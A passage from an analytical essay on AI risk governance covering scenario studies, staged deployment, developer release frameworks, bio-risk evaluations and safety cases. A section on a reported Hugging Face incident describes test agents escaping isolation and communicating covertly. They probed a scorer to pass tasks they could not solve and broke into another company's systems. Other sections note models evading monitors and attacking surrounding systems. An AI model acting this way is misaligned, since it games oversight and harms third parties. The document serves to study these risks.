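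The law was Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to mark AI-generated content and to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts. The researchers started from an existing list of 50 types of harm, such as job loss and polarization. For each type, GPT-4 wrote three stories of about 300 words set in the United States in 2029, then rewrote each one as if the law were in force. Two of the researchers checked whether the stories depicted the intended harm. They dropped 11 types, including discrimination, that GPT-4 could not reliably depict, which left 117 pairs of stories.

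The 234 raters, all living in the United States, each read three pairs, so that six people rated every pair. Half of them saw the version with the law first. They scored each story from 1 to 5 on four questions, with these average results:

| Question | Without the law | Change with the law |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | 3.66 | −0.38 |
| How many people could it affect? | 3.79 | −0.23 |
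| How specific is it to vulnerable people? | 3.06 | −0.13 |
| How plausible is the story? | 3.94 | −0.03 |

Perceived severity fell most for legal rights, by 0.89, although the only harm left in that group was copyright infringement. It fell by 0.63 for harms to workers and 0.56 for political harms. Barnett and colleagues found no statistically significant change for education, security or social cohesion, and they suggest that these areas may need other policies. That conclusion is weakly supported for education and security, because each had only six pairs of stories and a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

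The bigger problem is that the raters judged stories written by GPT-4, and those stories already included the law's effects. In one pair, an AI system generates a false scandal that drives a politician out of an election. In the version with the law, the article carries an "AI-generated" label and readers all pay attention to the fact-checkers. Raters would naturally find this less severe, but a government would need to find out whether real readers notice such labels and then change their minds. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the stories largely assume effective enforcement.

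The stories can also get the law wrong. In a pair that the researchers reproduce in full, a young journalist called Emily trusts articles labelled "AI-generated" because she knows that a human editor has reviewed them. This is nearly the opposite of Article 50, which exempts AI-written text from the disclosure rule if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A label is therefore, if anything, a sign that nobody has reviewed the text. Raters still found the stories quite plausible overall, which suggests that plausibility to ordinary readers is a weak check on accuracy.

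Some of the fall in severity could also come from the rewriting itself. Raters knew that the second story was a rewritten version of the first, and no group read a version rewritten without a law or with an irrelevant one. Changing the order in which people read the two versions does not rule out that effect of rewriting.

A difference of 0.38 points is thus evidence about how people respond to GPT-4's account of a law that works, not an estimate of how much harm the law would prevent. The method could still help a government decide what to test. For instance, the stories about people growing tired of the news seemed slightly worse with the law, perhaps because labels give readers one more thing to think about. The change was too small to count as a finding, but researchers could test the idea cheaply by showing real readers a page of news with and without labels. Barnett and colleagues recommend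 the method for this kind of preliminary work, before more expensive experiments and pilot programmes.

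## The view that small, reversible deployments should replace scenarios

A government would learn more about AI labels from a trial with a few hundred real readers than from any number of stories about imaginary readers. Writers in a tradition that includes the philosophers John Dewey and Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom apply this idea much more widely. They think people should introduce a policy or a technology in small steps, watch what happens and correct their mistakes, because no one can work out all the consequences in advance.

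The best-known argument for this view is the "dilemma of control", which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what its social effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. In 1908, manufacturers and governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but they could not foresee the air pollution. Collingridge recommended keeping technology easy to change rather than trying to improve the forecasts.

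### Treating a new technology as an experiment

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. In his view, introducing an experimental technology is already an experiment on society, so it should be run responsibly.

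Van de Poel thinks surprises will remain however hard people try to anticipate consequences, though he does not object to their trying. He also shares Nordmann's worry about focusing on remote possibilities, and gives the example of "grey goo", in which self-replicating robots consume all the matter on the planet. Eric Drexler, who came up with the idea, later agreed that it was unlikely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention. Van de Poel also cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that trying to prevent foreseen risks often makes people less able to cope with unforeseen ones. For example, an AI company that assigns all its safety staff to one imagined attack may have nobody free when something else goes wrong.

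The best argument for small deployments is that they can reveal problems nobody has thought of. Robust decision making can test an option against millions of futures, but only futures that its analysts and their models can produce, and real users can do things that fall outside all of them.

An experiment on society still needs rules, and the obvious one, from medicine, is informed consent. Van de Poel thinks it is both too demanding and impossible to apply fully. A reactor accident would affect a whole region, so asking everyone for consent would give each resident a veto. People also cannot give informed consent to risks that nobody knows about. He therefore starts from broader principles of medical ethics, which concern avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly. From these he derives 16 conditions, which include the following:

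- The organisers have first used other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests.
- They monitor the results, and are able and willing to change or stop the experiment.
- They contain the risks as far as reasonably possible, expand deliberately and avoid making society dependent on the technology.
- They can reasonably expect some benefit to society.
- Everyone knows who is responsible for monitoring and stopping the experiment.
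- A democratically legitimate body approves it, and the people affected know about it, can influence it and can withdraw.
- The benefits and dangers are fairly distributed, and the organisers can reverse any harm or, failing that, compensate for it.

Van de Poel treats these as duties that stronger moral reasons can override. He asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit because weighing benefits against risks would require the knowledge that the experiment is supposed to provide. This is consistent, but it makes safety depend heavily on containment. A technology with a modest benefit and a small chance of catastrophe could meet the benefit condition, so the organisers must be right that the catastrophe cannot happen during the trial.

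### Staged access to AI models

AI companies can follow some of this advice because they usually run their models on their own servers. They can choose the first users, watch what those users do and end their access.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that its model Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and on the fixed flaws it could disclose. It also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

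Eight weeks later, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it added about 150 organisations to the project. It said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws was now slower than finding them. This gives the company worried about hospitals some evidence that repairs would lag behind attacks if it published the weights.

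Anthropic has since released a more restricted version of its most capable models to the public. According to its page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that limit what it does in dangerous areas, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos.

OpenAI took a much bigger first step with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get it within days. OpenAI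 blocked most of them from using it for advanced cybersecurity work, such as writing exploits (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Android Central). A small group of testers could do this work first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders later.

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first and planned to keep adjusting them as people used the model. Within a few days, a company may discover that a safeguard is blocking ordinary work, because customers will complain, but that is too soon to discover that criminals are gradually learning to get round it.

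Data from one release can also help predict how the next model will behave. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI describes taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next reply. In tests on GPT-5 models, this method correctly predicted 92 per cent of the time whether errors would become more or less common, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Unlike GPT-4's stories about 2029, these forecasts can soon be publicly checked and proved wrong. But old conversations cannot show what people will ask once they realise a new model can do something its predecessor could not.

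### What a first stage can miss

The first users in a staged release are often the people least likely to misuse the model. Anthropic chose organisations that defend important systems and required the second group to meet its security standards. If none of them uses the model to attack a hospital, we learn almost nothing about what criminal gangs would do with it. The trial is much better evidence about the benefits to defenders than about the harm from attackers.

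It can also be hard to tell what caused a change. According to *Editors' Overview*, an introduction to papers on technology as experiment, the philosopher Kroes argues that "control" loses its standard scientific meaning when applied to technology in society. If attacks on hospitals rise after a release, researchers cannot observe how many would have happened without it.

Other harms are too rare to appear in a small trial. If *n* independent uses of a model produce no case of some behaviour, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate is below about 3/*n*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. A behaviour that never appeared in a sample of that size could still occur once in 18,000 tasks, or about 55 times a day if customers ran a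 million tasks daily.

Some effects do not exist on a small scale. Monitoring the first hundred cars in a city, however carefully, would not have revealed the smog that a million would cause. Other effects take too long to appear. Van de Poel notes that engineers have more than 50 years' experience of running reactors, but this covers very little of the 10,000 years for which nuclear waste may need safe storage.

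A company could lengthen each stage, but it does not control its competitors. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and thought those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's trial could therefore lose much of its protective value before the company learned what it needed to know.

### Steps that nobody can take back

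*The Need for Governance by Experimentation* points out, in a discussion of biofuels, that calling a deployment an experiment suggests that the organisers can cancel or adjust it and that people can withdraw. Publishing a model's weights does not fit this description. Even if only ten people download them on the first day, any of the ten can pass them on, so the release cannot be kept small.

The company can offer the model on its servers first, but only some of the resulting evidence will apply to the published weights. It may learn how useful the model is to medical researchers. It will learn much less about misuse, because it can monitor its own servers and ban accounts, but can do neither with a downloaded copy.

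Access through a company's servers is easier to withdraw. After a US government directive, Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5, and later restored it, with the government's approval, for a set of American organisations. But ending access does not undo what users have already done. Someone who used the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software still knows about the flaw. Withdrawal also becomes harder as customers come to rely on a model, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. Staged access avoids the dilemma only if the company learns about the harm before its customers become too dependent to give up the model.

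### The Hugging Face incident

Van de Poel's condition that laboratory tests should come first assumes that a test is safer than a deployment. But in July 2026, OpenAI's test of its models' hacking abilities led the models to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI ran the tests to find out what the models could do and which safeguards they would need in deployment. It therefore used fewer safeguards than it did for its customers. It intended to keep the models off the internet and to prevent the agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) from communicating, but the agents got around both restrictions.

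METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 took part in the attack. METR found that they mainly seemed to be looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks they could not solve. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

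The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, and connected it to the breach the next day. An internal team had seen some of the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who responded to a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. They fixed the immediate security problem, and testing resumed.

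METR's account is more independent than OpenAI's, but it has limits. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had so many long records that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also did not check OpenAI's claims about its response, including that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but it is easier to design a monitor for an incident that has already happened.

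Someone who favours learning by doing could cite the incident as support. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and changed its training, monitoring and security. It also built a new test that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task. OpenAI reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Nobody would have known to build quite this test from scenarios alone.

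But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the experiment, and could not withdraw because it did not know about it. What OpenAI learned does not make that fair. The incident also shows a drawback of restricting access. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the breach, the safeguards on other companies' hosted models could not distinguish its staff from attackers, so the staff used a model with published weights on their own computers instead.

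### Planning the first step

OpenAI's tests were a small step only if the isolation held. To choose a first trial, a company has to imagine how it might affect people outside the company. OpenAI staff had already seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, so they could easily have asked what would happen if hundreds of agents did the same during a hacking test, and whether anyone would notice before the agents reached another company. Even without a probability, a plausible answer would have been a reason to turn on the existing monitoring first.

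The company considering whether to publish its model's weights might first offer the model on its servers to 50 hospital security teams for three months. It could use the scenario about the criminal gang to decide what to measure, such as how long the hospitals take to repair each flaw the model finds, and when to stop. It might end the trial if anyone outside the 50 teams gains access, or pause it if the list of unrepaired flaws grows for four weeks in a row. It should choose these conditions before the trial begins, because later it will have customers who want to continue and staff who have worked hard on the project.

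The conditions must also set out who can stop the trial and how quickly. After the July incident, OpenAI told staff to pause the relevant activity after the most serious alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI expected the monitoring to add roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Such a rule works only if the monitor raises an alert. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than the previous model to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade monitoring when testers instruct it to. A company relying on that reasoning should therefore also consider a scenario in which something goes wrong during the trial and the monitor raises no alert.

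Finally, the company can judge whether a step is reversible by imagining that it cancels the trial tomorrow and working out what would remain. The security teams would lose access to the model but keep their lists of flaws, which a thief might copy. One such scenario, if its assumptions are correct, is enough to show that the company could not fully undo the trial. Showing that it could undo everything is much harder, because the company would have to rule out lasting effects that nobody has thought of.

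## How AI developers use scenarios in release decisions

A company has to decide that a model is safe enough before offering it to even its first 50 users. The largest AI developers now make this decision using written procedures partly borrowed from older industries. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten techniques that such industries use. They listed scenario analysis as a way to identify risks, alongside fishbone diagrams, which trace an event back to its possible causes. They suggested other techniques for analysing risks, such as Delphi studies, and for evaluating them, such as risk matrices, which plot likelihood against severity. They did not expect these techniques to be sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI, but thought companies should at least learn what other industries already knew.

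The European Union's procedure follows the same order. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes how developers of the most capable models should identify, analyse and accept or reject the risks. The Code is voluntary, and a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act, although following the Code is not conclusive proof that it does.

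### A release decision under the EU Code

Suppose the company that fears an attack on hospitals has signed the Code and wants to publish its model's weights. It starts by listing the risks (Measure 2.1), which must always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The company looks for other risks using what it knows about its model, similar models and past incidents. It also considers features that could make each risk worse. Some resemble Hansson's marks of seriousness, such as harm that sets off chain reactions or cannot be reversed. Another feature is that very few people can cause the harm.

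Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle in a recital, particularly for risks where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". The consequence they draw is modest. When signatories identify risks, they should take into account how quickly people are adopting models and how quickly the models are improving. Precaution can therefore put a risk on the list before there is good evidence for it, but the recital does not tell the company what to do about that risk. (Whether precaution is a good principle for choosing is a separate question.)

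Next, the company writes scenarios for each risk (Measure 2.2). This requirement is one sentence long and lets the company choose an appropriate number of scenarios and level of detail. The company does not have to write the opposite scenario, in which hospital staff repair their network first.

The next three measures add most of the detail. The company first gathers information that does not depend on its own model (3.1). A market analysis could show whether a published model is already as good as the company's at breaking into networks, which would help the company apply Hansson's test of alternative causes. Incident records could show how such attacks usually succeed. The company then tests its model (3.2), for example with sets of questions or with human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look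 for unexpected behaviour. Finally, the company models the risk (3.3) by specifying how the model could lead to the harm. This breaks a scenario such as "a gang attacks a hospital" into a chain of events, so the company can see which links it has evidence for.

The company must then estimate how likely and severe the harm is (3.4). It can use numbers, perhaps from risk models based on expert estimates, or enter "unlikely" and "high impact" in a risk matrix. Using words avoids false precision, but two companies could both write "unlikely" when one means 1 in 10 and the other means 1 in 10,000.

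Under Commitment 4, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it writes itself and must describe and justify. For the four risks that are always on the list, the criteria must include tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's capabilities and people may get around its safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, the company cannot go ahead and must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

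Before the release, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these developers. In it, the company must justify the decision and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In the hospital case, one condition might be that criminals find a way to remove the model's refusals. The company must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can see the behavior behind each score.

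A company that has written down the conditions under which its argument would fail will find it harder to ignore those conditions later. But the company still sets the limit itself, so two signatories could agree on every scenario and estimate, choose different criteria, and make opposite decisions.

The procedure also doesn't settle the company's original question, which was whether publishing the weights was better than offering the model through its own servers. Under the Code, the company determines whether the risks of a release are acceptable, and they could be acceptable for both options. Samwald and colleagues do compare a model with what is already available in one place. They exempt it from the Code's requirements for protection against theft if anyone can already download a more capable model. This is close to Hansson's test of alternative causes, because stealing the weaker model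 would give a thief little that was not already freely available.

### What the developers publish

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) publicly summarizes how the company follows the Code. OpenAI develops scenarios and threat models for severe harm, including a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A threat model is a developer's account of who or what could cause harm with a model, by what steps, and with what result. OpenAI estimates these risks using tiers that describe what a model could do or help someone do.

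For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. It reaches the third tier if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and make certain biological threats without human intervention.

The fixed 2021 baseline accounts for cumulative improvements. If OpenAI compared each new model with the best one already available, a series of small improvements could take novices from certain failure to likely success without any single release counting as meaningful help. With a fixed baseline, however, a model can reach the tier even if novices could get the same help from a competitor's model, so reaching it does not show that withholding the model would make anyone safer.

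OpenAI describes its tests as measuring proxies. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. The company treats each round of testing as showing the minimum a model can do, because users may later find better ways to use it. It makes a "holistic judgment" from test results, expert opinion and other evidence. It has sometimes assumed that a model had reached a threshold because it could not rule this out. It still has no settled approach to harmful manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may often work better for that risk than testing beforehand.

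Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the company's two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. (A system card is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes when it releases the model.) Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, as are the 5.2 versions. In the first threat model, CB-1, a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. In the second, CB-2, a well-funded team uses a model to develop and spread a new weapon instead of having to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

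Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind considers the main ways a model could cause severe harm and works out the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. It calls these "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to notice when a model is approaching one.

| Developer | What scenarios determine | What tests contribute | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
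| OpenAI | The tiers | Scores that can help rule out a tier | Whether all the evidence together shows that the model has reached a tier |
| Anthropic | The thresholds, such as CB-1 and CB-2 | Comparisons with novices, specialists and earlier models | Whether the model's weaknesses stop it from replacing rare experts |
| Google DeepMind | The critical capability levels | Early warnings that a model is near a level | Whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough |

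In all three cases, the scenarios determine what the developer tests. If the scenario is about a novice working alone, the developer tests what novices can do with the model and may never find out that it is much more useful to experts. Good tests cannot make up for a missing scenario, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

### One link in a biological attack

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices with part of the laboratory work that a biological attack would require. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. About four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6 per cent).

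The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a smaller effect. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with a change in the success rate anywhere from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6. A rise of 6 points would have nearly doubled the rate. The group with AI also did slightly better on most individual tasks, though chance could explain this.

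In September 2026, Anthropic had to decide how to classify Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

The trial is most relevant to CB-1, which concerns people with only basic training. Anthropic's decision does not necessarily contradict the trial, because the models tested were more than a year old and Anthropic does not claim to have proved that its models meet this threshold. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident either way, and that it has treated earlier models as CB-1 as a precaution.

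Anthropic also had results from computer-based tests of Mythos 5.1, a model it found only modestly different from Opus 5.5 in this area. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about designing the process of acquiring a pathogen, slightly above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions on which experts averaged 0.22. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would form a dangerous virus and still get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to stop using this last test because a design can pass even if it would not work in a laboratory.

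None of these tests required the model, or anyone using it, to do the physical work. Only another trial could show whether today's models would help novices complete the sequence, or whether novices would still fail at the bench however good their instructions were. Anthropic has chosen to apply CB-1 safeguards without waiting for that trial.

The trial provides very little evidence about CB-2, which concerns whether the model can replace the one specialist a well-funded team cannot find. Such a team would already include people who can do laboratory work, so even a trial with 10,000 novices and the latest models would not resolve this.

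### How Anthropic judged the higher threshold

Anthropic has automated tests related to CB-2. In one, a model receives measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts the measurements of others, and designs new sequences. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market. Mythos 5.1 scored above the group's 90th percentile at prediction, and Anthropic concluded that it matched the best of them overall. In the other test, the model predicted whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble properly, and it did better than a simple use of a specialised protein model.

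Anthropic describes good results on these tests as "necessary but insufficient" signs of the underlying abilities. The tests are therefore most informative when a model fails, because a model that cannot design a short RNA sequence is unlikely to replace a world-leading specialist. If a model passes, its developer needs other evidence that it remains below the threshold.

Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the help of Mythos 5.1 and to rate that help from 0 to 4, where 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 is like consulting a world-leading one. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. No expert in these tests has given any model a 4. These ratings are some evidence against CB-2, but the chemists' disagreement shows that the result can depend heavily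 on which experts the company asks.

In another exercise, the model appeared closer to the threshold. Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, paired five biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists, and three had general microbiologists. Anthropic calls this a tabletop exercise, though it was a timed planning task rather than a crisis rehearsal.

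The specialist teams scored slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought they could not have completed the task without the model. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed subtle problems, such as a conflict between several resistance genes that was missing from the model's answers.

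Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, even if generalists using it can nearly match specialists, because it judged that the model has weaknesses only an expert could make up for. The model rarely produced ideas that the reviewers found new, and it kept returning to the same design. Its plans were too optimistic until somebody challenged them. It sometimes misreported the findings of papers, and some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses. A team without a specialist might not notice these mistakes, which would compound over a long project.

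This argument is reasonable but has gaps. The exercise lasted 16 hours, whereas a real team could spend months learning where the model goes wrong and could test its suggestions in a laboratory. Anthropic found that better tools and instructions partly corrected the weaknesses, though the model still lacked ideas and knowledge. Most participants also used an earlier version of the model without its usual safety training, which may have exaggerated the weaknesses. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

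Anthropic justified its decision about Opus 5.5 largely by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1, so the decision depends on its judgments about earlier models. It found that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. It had in turn compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5, released in June. Anthropic called its decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

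Small improvements can add up unnoticed in a chain of comparisons like this, a risk that OpenAI's fixed baseline is meant to avoid. Anthropic partly guards against it by checking each model against the same list of weaknesses. The threshold itself can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, lists a new definition of the threshold for novel weapons.

Outsiders can check the decision only to a limited extent. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic relied heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. These are difficult for others to repeat, especially because the public cannot access the unrestricted model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that Frontier Design and METR tested the new model before release. But METR (2026) tested whether Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research, not whether it could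 help with weapons, and did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

### Safeguards and monitoring

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the decision did not depend entirely on being right about CB-2. The safeguards restrict some research that could be useful for both medicine and weapons. They might still prevent harm if the model is more dangerous than the experts thought.

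Filters work only if they are switched on. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had published in February. Somebody had to check whether the filters were running, because no test of the model's capabilities or the filters' effectiveness would have revealed the problem.

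Monitoring can also provide evidence about whether anyone will try to misuse the model, a part of the scenario that no test before release can cover. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. The work could have led to better vaccines, but Anthropic was more suspicious because it was to take place at a military institute.

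The case shows that people ask models for help with this kind of work, but not how many do so without Anthropic noticing. It also shows how hard it can be to interpret a request, since a vaccine researcher and a weapons developer might ask for the same thing.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them. For a model that people can use only through a company's servers, part of a safety case about biological weapons might look like this:

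1. The company has identified all the important ways in which people could use the model to develop or spread a biological weapon. (Scenarios)
2. The model could give dangerous help with only some of the steps involved. (Tests and expert judgement)
3. The filters block nearly all requests for this help, even from people who are trying to get round them. (Tests)
4. The filters cover everyone who has access to the model. (Records)
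5. The company would notice and stop most of the people who did get through. (Monitoring and exercises)
6. The remaining risk meets the company's acceptance criterion. (A calculation or judgement, combined with a value)

Anyone who disagrees with the conclusion can now say which premise they reject, and the company knows what to recheck if something changes. Anthropic's missing filters, for example, would make the fourth premise false without affecting the second or third. If Anthropic had listed this premise and assigned someone to check it every week, it might have discovered the gap much sooner.

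Anthropic already makes a similar argument about misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims, some with supporting claims. The third is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects the model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. The sixth is that if a model did have this problem, other measures would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

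Together, the two claims imply a lower risk than either does alone. Anthropic gives no numbers, but if "very unlikely" meant 2 per cent and "somewhat likely" meant 60 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe by this route would be at most 2 per cent × 40 per cent, or 0.8 per cent. However, the same mistake could undermine both claims, because a model that is good at hiding its aims from testers may also be good at hiding its actions from monitors.

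Anthropic's seventh claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient". This resembles the Reactor Safety Study's assumption that its event trees included every important accident, and it is just as hard to prove. Stating it separately at least invites people to look for a scenario that Anthropic missed, and lets readers apply Ord and colleagues' formula to a specific claim.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI safety researchers' existing proposals for safety cases have serious limitations and should draw more on the methods of safety engineers. This matters because finding the ways a system could cause harm, preferably early enough to change its design, is harder than arranging an argument into numbered claims. If a company starts writing its safety case when the model is finished and customers are waiting, it will be tempted to look only for evidence that supports a release.

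AI developers could reply that they cannot simply copy older industries. Engineers know what each valve in a reactor is for and how often similar valves fail, but nobody knows this about the individual numbers in a model's weights. This is a good reason to expect AI safety cases to be weaker and to rely on them less. Developers still have reason to search for hazards, because that search depends less on this kind of knowledge.

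In September 2026, OpenAI proposed making a safety case a condition for continuing a training run, much earlier than a release decision. The Hugging Face incident showed why that might be necessary, because OpenAI's models caused harm while the company was still testing them. The EU Code (Samwald et al.) already covers development to some extent. It requires signatories to run simpler tests at chosen points during a model's life, which can include stages of training, but requires a full assessment only before the model goes on the market and when certain later conditions apply.

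A safety case for continued training is partly about a model that does not exist yet. The developer can test the current version, but it also has to argue that the next few weeks of training will not produce an ability its security cannot handle. It might predict this from the progress of earlier models, or assume the worst and strengthen its security first. If it cannot make the argument, it can pause the run and keep the current version. The delay may be very expensive, but the developer can resume training later.

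Someone would also need to decide whether the safety case is good enough. If the company that wants to continue training decides this itself, it will be tempted to accept a weak argument, just as it is before a release, and even fewer outsiders will know that the model exists. An independent reviewer would need access to unfinished models and the authority to keep the run paused until the company answers the reviewer's objections.

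## Whether scenario exercises improve judgement

AI developers let scenarios determine what they test, which makes sense only if working through scenarios improves people's judgement. Improved judgement could mean that participants predict more accurately, notice options and gaps they had missed, or just feel more confident. These can happen separately; for example, a team can discover that nobody knows the password for the emergency shutdown and still be no better at predicting attacks. Extra confidence is a benefit only if the team has also become more accurate.

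### Acting out a conflict

The most encouraging results on accuracy come from role-play. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) compared three ways of predicting the decisions made in real conflicts. He disguised the conflicts and gave forecasters a list of possible decisions. Some students read the description and chose the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same using any method they liked. Other students took the roles of the parties and acted out the dispute, and Green counted their decision as a forecast.

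Across six conflicts, the role-players were right 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the unaided students 28 per cent. In one of the six, the parties did not interact with each other. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, left that one out and added three others. These are the percentages of correct forecasts, with "chance" meaning a random pick from the list:

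| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker and supermarkets, over selling its goods | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Two telephone companies, over a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
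| Managers at a steel company, over an investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee and her manager, over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over water from the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
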